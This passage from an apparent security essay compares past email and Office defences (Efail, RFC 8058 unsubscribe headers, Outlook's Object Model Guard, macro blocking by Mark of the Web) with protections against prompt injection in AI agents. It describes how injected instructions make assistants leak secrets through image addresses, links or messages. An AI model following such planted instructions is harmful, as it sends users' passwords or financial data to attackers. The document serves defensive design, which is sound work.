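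Poddebniak and colleagues consider blocking requests a short-term measure. They recommend that email programs keep encrypted and unencrypted parts of a message separate, much as the same-origin policy separates websites, and that the encryption standards require programs to reject altered messages. An AI assistant can't easily do the same, and the nearest equivalent is CaMeL's quarantined model.

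An image proxy wouldn't have solved the problem either, because it would have passed the decrypted text on to the attacker's server. The Efail paper, published more than four years after Google introduced its proxy, lists Gmail among the S/MIME programs with a leak but doesn't discuss what the proxy did. AI image leaks work the same way, because the model reads the user's data and then adds the secret to the image's address. A proxy would hide a ChatGPT user's IP address from the owner of a planted picture, but it would still send the owner any stolen password in the picture's address. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft's own servers acted as the proxy.

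### Software that opens every link

Loading a picture seldom changes anything on the sender's server, but opening a link sometimes does. Marketing emails often contain a List-Unsubscribe header, a normally hidden line with a web address for leaving the mailing list. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that anti-spam software often fetches every address in such lines. The sender can't tell these requests from a person's, so the software accidentally unsubscribed people who wanted the emails. Google's Web Accelerator had caused similar accidents by opening links that deleted things.

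Senders added a page that asked people to confirm that they wanted to unsubscribe. This stopped accidental unsubscribes but made it harder to leave a list, so annoyed recipients reported the emails as junk instead. Senders dislike junk reports even more than lost subscribers, because the reports may lead email providers to put all of a sender's messages in the junk folder.

RFC 8058, a standard by Levine and Herkula, restores one-click unsubscribing. The sender adds another hidden line to show that the address supports this. When the user chooses to unsubscribe, the email program sends that address a POST request containing the fixed text `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. A scanner that only opens the address sends a GET request, which the sender can treat as a visit to the confirmation page.

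Levine and Herkula added several precautions. The sender has to sign both hidden lines, so that a program can check which organisation's mail system signed them. The address should contain a code that outsiders can't guess, or an attacker could unsubscribe other people. The request must not include cookies. Its text is always the same because a malicious sender could otherwise make the email program fill in a form on somebody else's website. The program also needs the user's consent, but the standard lets the program's maker decide how to get it.

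The Certified Senders Alliance's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) says that the one-click unsubscribe standard solves the problem of accidental unsubscribes, but the paper gives no figures. According to GlockApps' *RFC 8058 Explained*, Gmail now requires companies that send large amounts of marketing email to offer one-click unsubscribing.

The fixed text would be useful for AI agents too. If an agent can send only a request whose content the developer wrote in advance, an injection can't add the user's bank balance to it. The software would also have to copy the address unchanged from the signed email, because otherwise the model could put the balance in the address.

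Levine and Herkula assumed that only a person would recognise the confirmation page and respond to it. An AI agent can also read the page and press the button, so the page is less useful now because a click no longer shows that a person wanted to unsubscribe.

### Outlook's warnings

The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread through Microsoft's email program, Outlook. Other programs can control Outlook through an automation interface, and Microsoft (2001) explains that viruses of this kind used that interface to forward themselves to everyone in the address book. Mail merge, which sends a personal copy of a letter to each person on a list, also needs to read addresses and send many messages.

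Microsoft responded with an update for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000, which Slepner reported in *Outlook Security Update Now Available*. The update blocked attachment types that viruses often used. It also added Object Model Guard, which warned the user whenever another program tried to read the address book or send an email. Administrators could change how the warnings worked in their own organisations.

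Microsoft's *Description of known issues with the Outlook E-mail Security Update* describes how this affected ordinary work. The user could give programs access to the address book for up to ten minutes at a time, but had to approve each outgoing message separately, after waiting five seconds to click "Yes". A mail merge to 100 people therefore took over eight minutes, and someone had to stay at the computer throughout. Some companies had built pages inside Outlook that collected information from it. These stopped working if the user clicked "No", because their code didn't handle a refusal.

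The wait slowed mail merges as much as worms. It was still a reasonable defence, because a worm has to send a lot of email to spread, and a person who has to approve every message will probably notice. An attacker who wants a password from an AI agent needs only one message, so a five-second delay would offer much less protection.

The update also prevented programs from pressing Outlook's Send button, and administrators couldn't lift that restriction. People with disabilities often use voice input, on-screen keyboards or switch devices, which pressed the button in the way Microsoft had blocked. Microsoft advised the makers of these aids to send a keyboard shortcut such as Alt+S instead. That restored the Send command, but a malicious program that could imitate key presses could presumably use the shortcut too. Browsers have a similar problem when an agent's simulated click looks like a person's.

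The ten-minute approval for the address book was broader than users may have realised. *Code Security Changes in Outlook 2007* (Gregg, 2006) explains that it applied to every program that used the interface, not only the one that had triggered the warning. If someone approved ten minutes for a mail merge, a virus could read the address book during that time, though it would still need approval for each message it sent. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*, which covers earlier versions, describes the approval as covering a specified process, so the behaviour may have changed or one description may be wrong.

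Limiting approval to one program wouldn't be enough for an AI agent, because the same program may follow instructions from the user and then from a web page. If the user lets the agent send email for ten minutes, the approval also covers messages it sends on a web page's instructions. A narrower approval would have to name the recipient and the content, or the software would have to track where the agent's instructions came from.

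Some developers avoided the warnings by switching to Extended MAPI, another way of controlling Outlook that Object Model Guard didn't cover. Outlook 2007 removed much of the reason to switch, because by default it no longer showed the warnings on computers with up-to-date antivirus software that was actively scanning files. It kept checking the software's status and turned the warnings back on if protection lapsed. Gregg presents this as a way to keep Outlook secure without overwhelming people with messages.

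Microsoft had replaced warnings about particular actions with a check on the whole computer. The change spared legitimate programs many interruptions, but a worm too new for the antivirus software to recognise could now send email without a warning. These Microsoft documents do not give the number of worms the warnings stopped or the share of warnings people approved, so it is hard to say how much protection users lost.

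An antivirus check would do little about prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is a legitimate program that has read malicious text, and a scan would normally find nothing wrong with the program. Claude Code's auto mode compares each action with the user's request, which is closer to the question in Outlook's warning.

### Macros in files from the internet

Accountants and consultants use macros to automate their reports. Ducklin recounts in *Office macro security* that criminals have used macros to install malware since the 1990s. Office used to disable macros until the user clicked an "Enable content" button, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it.

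In February 2022 Microsoft announced that five Office programs for Windows would block macros in files from the internet, with no button to enable them. The programs recognise such files by the Mark of the Web, a note that Windows attaches to a file when someone downloads it or saves it from an email. The note records the file's origin as a zone number, and 3 means the internet.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how Office treats a marked file:

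1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a valid signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. Otherwise, the company's policy decides, if it has one.
4. If there is no policy and the user enabled this file's macros before the change, they run.
5. In all other cases, Office blocks them.

The user can still remove the mark by opening the file's properties and ticking "Unblock". An attacker can explain these steps in an email, but they take more work than clicking a button at the top of the document and give the victim more time to wonder why they are needed.

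The mark records where a file came from, which software can check, but not whether its macros are harmful, so a consultant's spreadsheet gets the same mark as a criminal's. Attachments from colleagues normally get no mark, according to a reply to customers under Microsoft's announcement, so an attacker who has taken over an employee's account may avoid the block. One customer reported that the same internal email produced marked files for some colleagues and unmarked files for others.

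Microsoft began blocking macros for users of a preview version in April 2022, then withdrew the change in early July, citing feedback. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft appears to reverse VBA macro-blocking* quotes a security researcher who had seen many macro attacks on civil society groups and called the reversal a "terrible idea". Ducklin attributes many of the complaints to organisations that shared documents through cloud services such as SharePoint and OneDrive. They thought of these servers as their own but hadn't configured Windows to treat them that way.

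The comments under the announcement show how the block affected some businesses. One customer's company produced Excel reports for clients and heard from them about the problem every day. Another had bought a signing certificate so that its clients' IT departments would trust its financial model.

Microsoft resumed the general rollout on 27 July after rewriting its instructions for SharePoint and shared folders. It mentioned no change to the rule itself. Companies can mark a website as trusted, but Microsoft warns in the instructions that this gives the whole site extra rights, including some unrelated to Office. Anthropic's approved address for file uploads had a similar weakness.

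### What attackers did next

Attackers began to change their methods before most users had the block. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* covers malicious email campaigns that the security company analysed from October 2021 to June 2022. IBM later compared the malicious emails it saw in 2023 with those from 2022.

| What the company counted | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
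| Macro attachments in campaigns (Proofpoint) | Down about 66% | October 2021 to June 2022 |
| Campaigns with container files or Windows shortcuts (Proofpoint) | Up nearly 175% | October 2021 to June 2022 |
| Emails with macro documents (IBM) | Down 93% | 2022 to 2023 |
| Emails with HTML smuggling (IBM) | Down 96% | 2022 to 2023 |

Container files, such as ZIP archives and disk images, were useful to attackers at the time because Windows marked the container but not always the document inside it. Anyone who opened an unmarked document still saw the old "Enable content" button. Attackers could also replace the document with a shortcut to a malicious program. Another method, HTML smuggling, uses an attached web page to assemble the malware inside the victim's browser. NCSC Ireland (2022), the country's cybersecurity centre, warned of all these methods in June 2022 and attributed the shift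 to Microsoft's changes.

Proofpoint's period ended before the general rollout in July, so its figures mostly reflect attackers preparing for the block. They also reflect an earlier change, announced in October 2021, that disabled an older kind of Excel macro. A single large criminal group could shift the figures, as one did in March 2022. IBM's 93% is better evidence that the block lasted, since it covers a year in which most versions of Office had the block.

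Some of the replacements didn't last. IBM found that disk images fell to a few percent of the containers and archives in malicious emails in 2023, probably because filters had started catching them. People rarely have a good reason to email a disk image, so filters can treat them as suspicious without disrupting much. Attackers then tried files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, for about three months, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files embedded in OneNote files too. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals changing their methods quickly and often during this period, largely because of the macro block.

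After restrictions removed the methods with few legitimate uses, many attackers moved to ordinary links and PDF files, which nearly everyone needs. IBM points out that companies can't block all emails with links or PDFs, because so much legitimate email contains them.

Neither company measured how many people the attacks harmed, so infections may not have fallen as much as macro attacks did. Still, a default setting can almost eliminate one route of attack, which years of warnings that users could click past had failed to do. Attackers may also switch routes when AI companies block one. If an assistant stops loading outside images, an attacker can try page fetches or messages, which are harder to remove because they are much of the reason people use agents.

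### Could an agent's software mark text in the same way?

An agent's software can label a web page or an email as coming from outside, as FIDES does, and refuse certain actions because of that label. The macro block suggests that such a label can be useful even though it records only a file's origin. It also suggests that companies will complain if the label doesn't fit how they share documents, and that the label has to stay attached when someone repackages the content.

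Agents have difficulty meeting the last requirement. Text can lose its label when an agent summarises it, saves it to memory or, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, passes it to another agent, just as a document could lose its mark when it came out of a container. Software can prevent this by labelling everything the model writes after reading outside text, but then nearly everything in a long conversation soon has the label.

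Office can turn off a macro and still show the figures in a spreadsheet because the macro is stored separately from the document's text. But in an email that an agent reads, the same sentence may be both instruction and information. The software can't let the model read that sentence without also letting it affect the model, so it has to restrict what the agent does afterwards.

Office's restriction on macros from outside affects only spreadsheet users who need them. An agent reads outside text in most of its useful work, so an equally strict rule would stop it from booking a hotel it had just found on the web.
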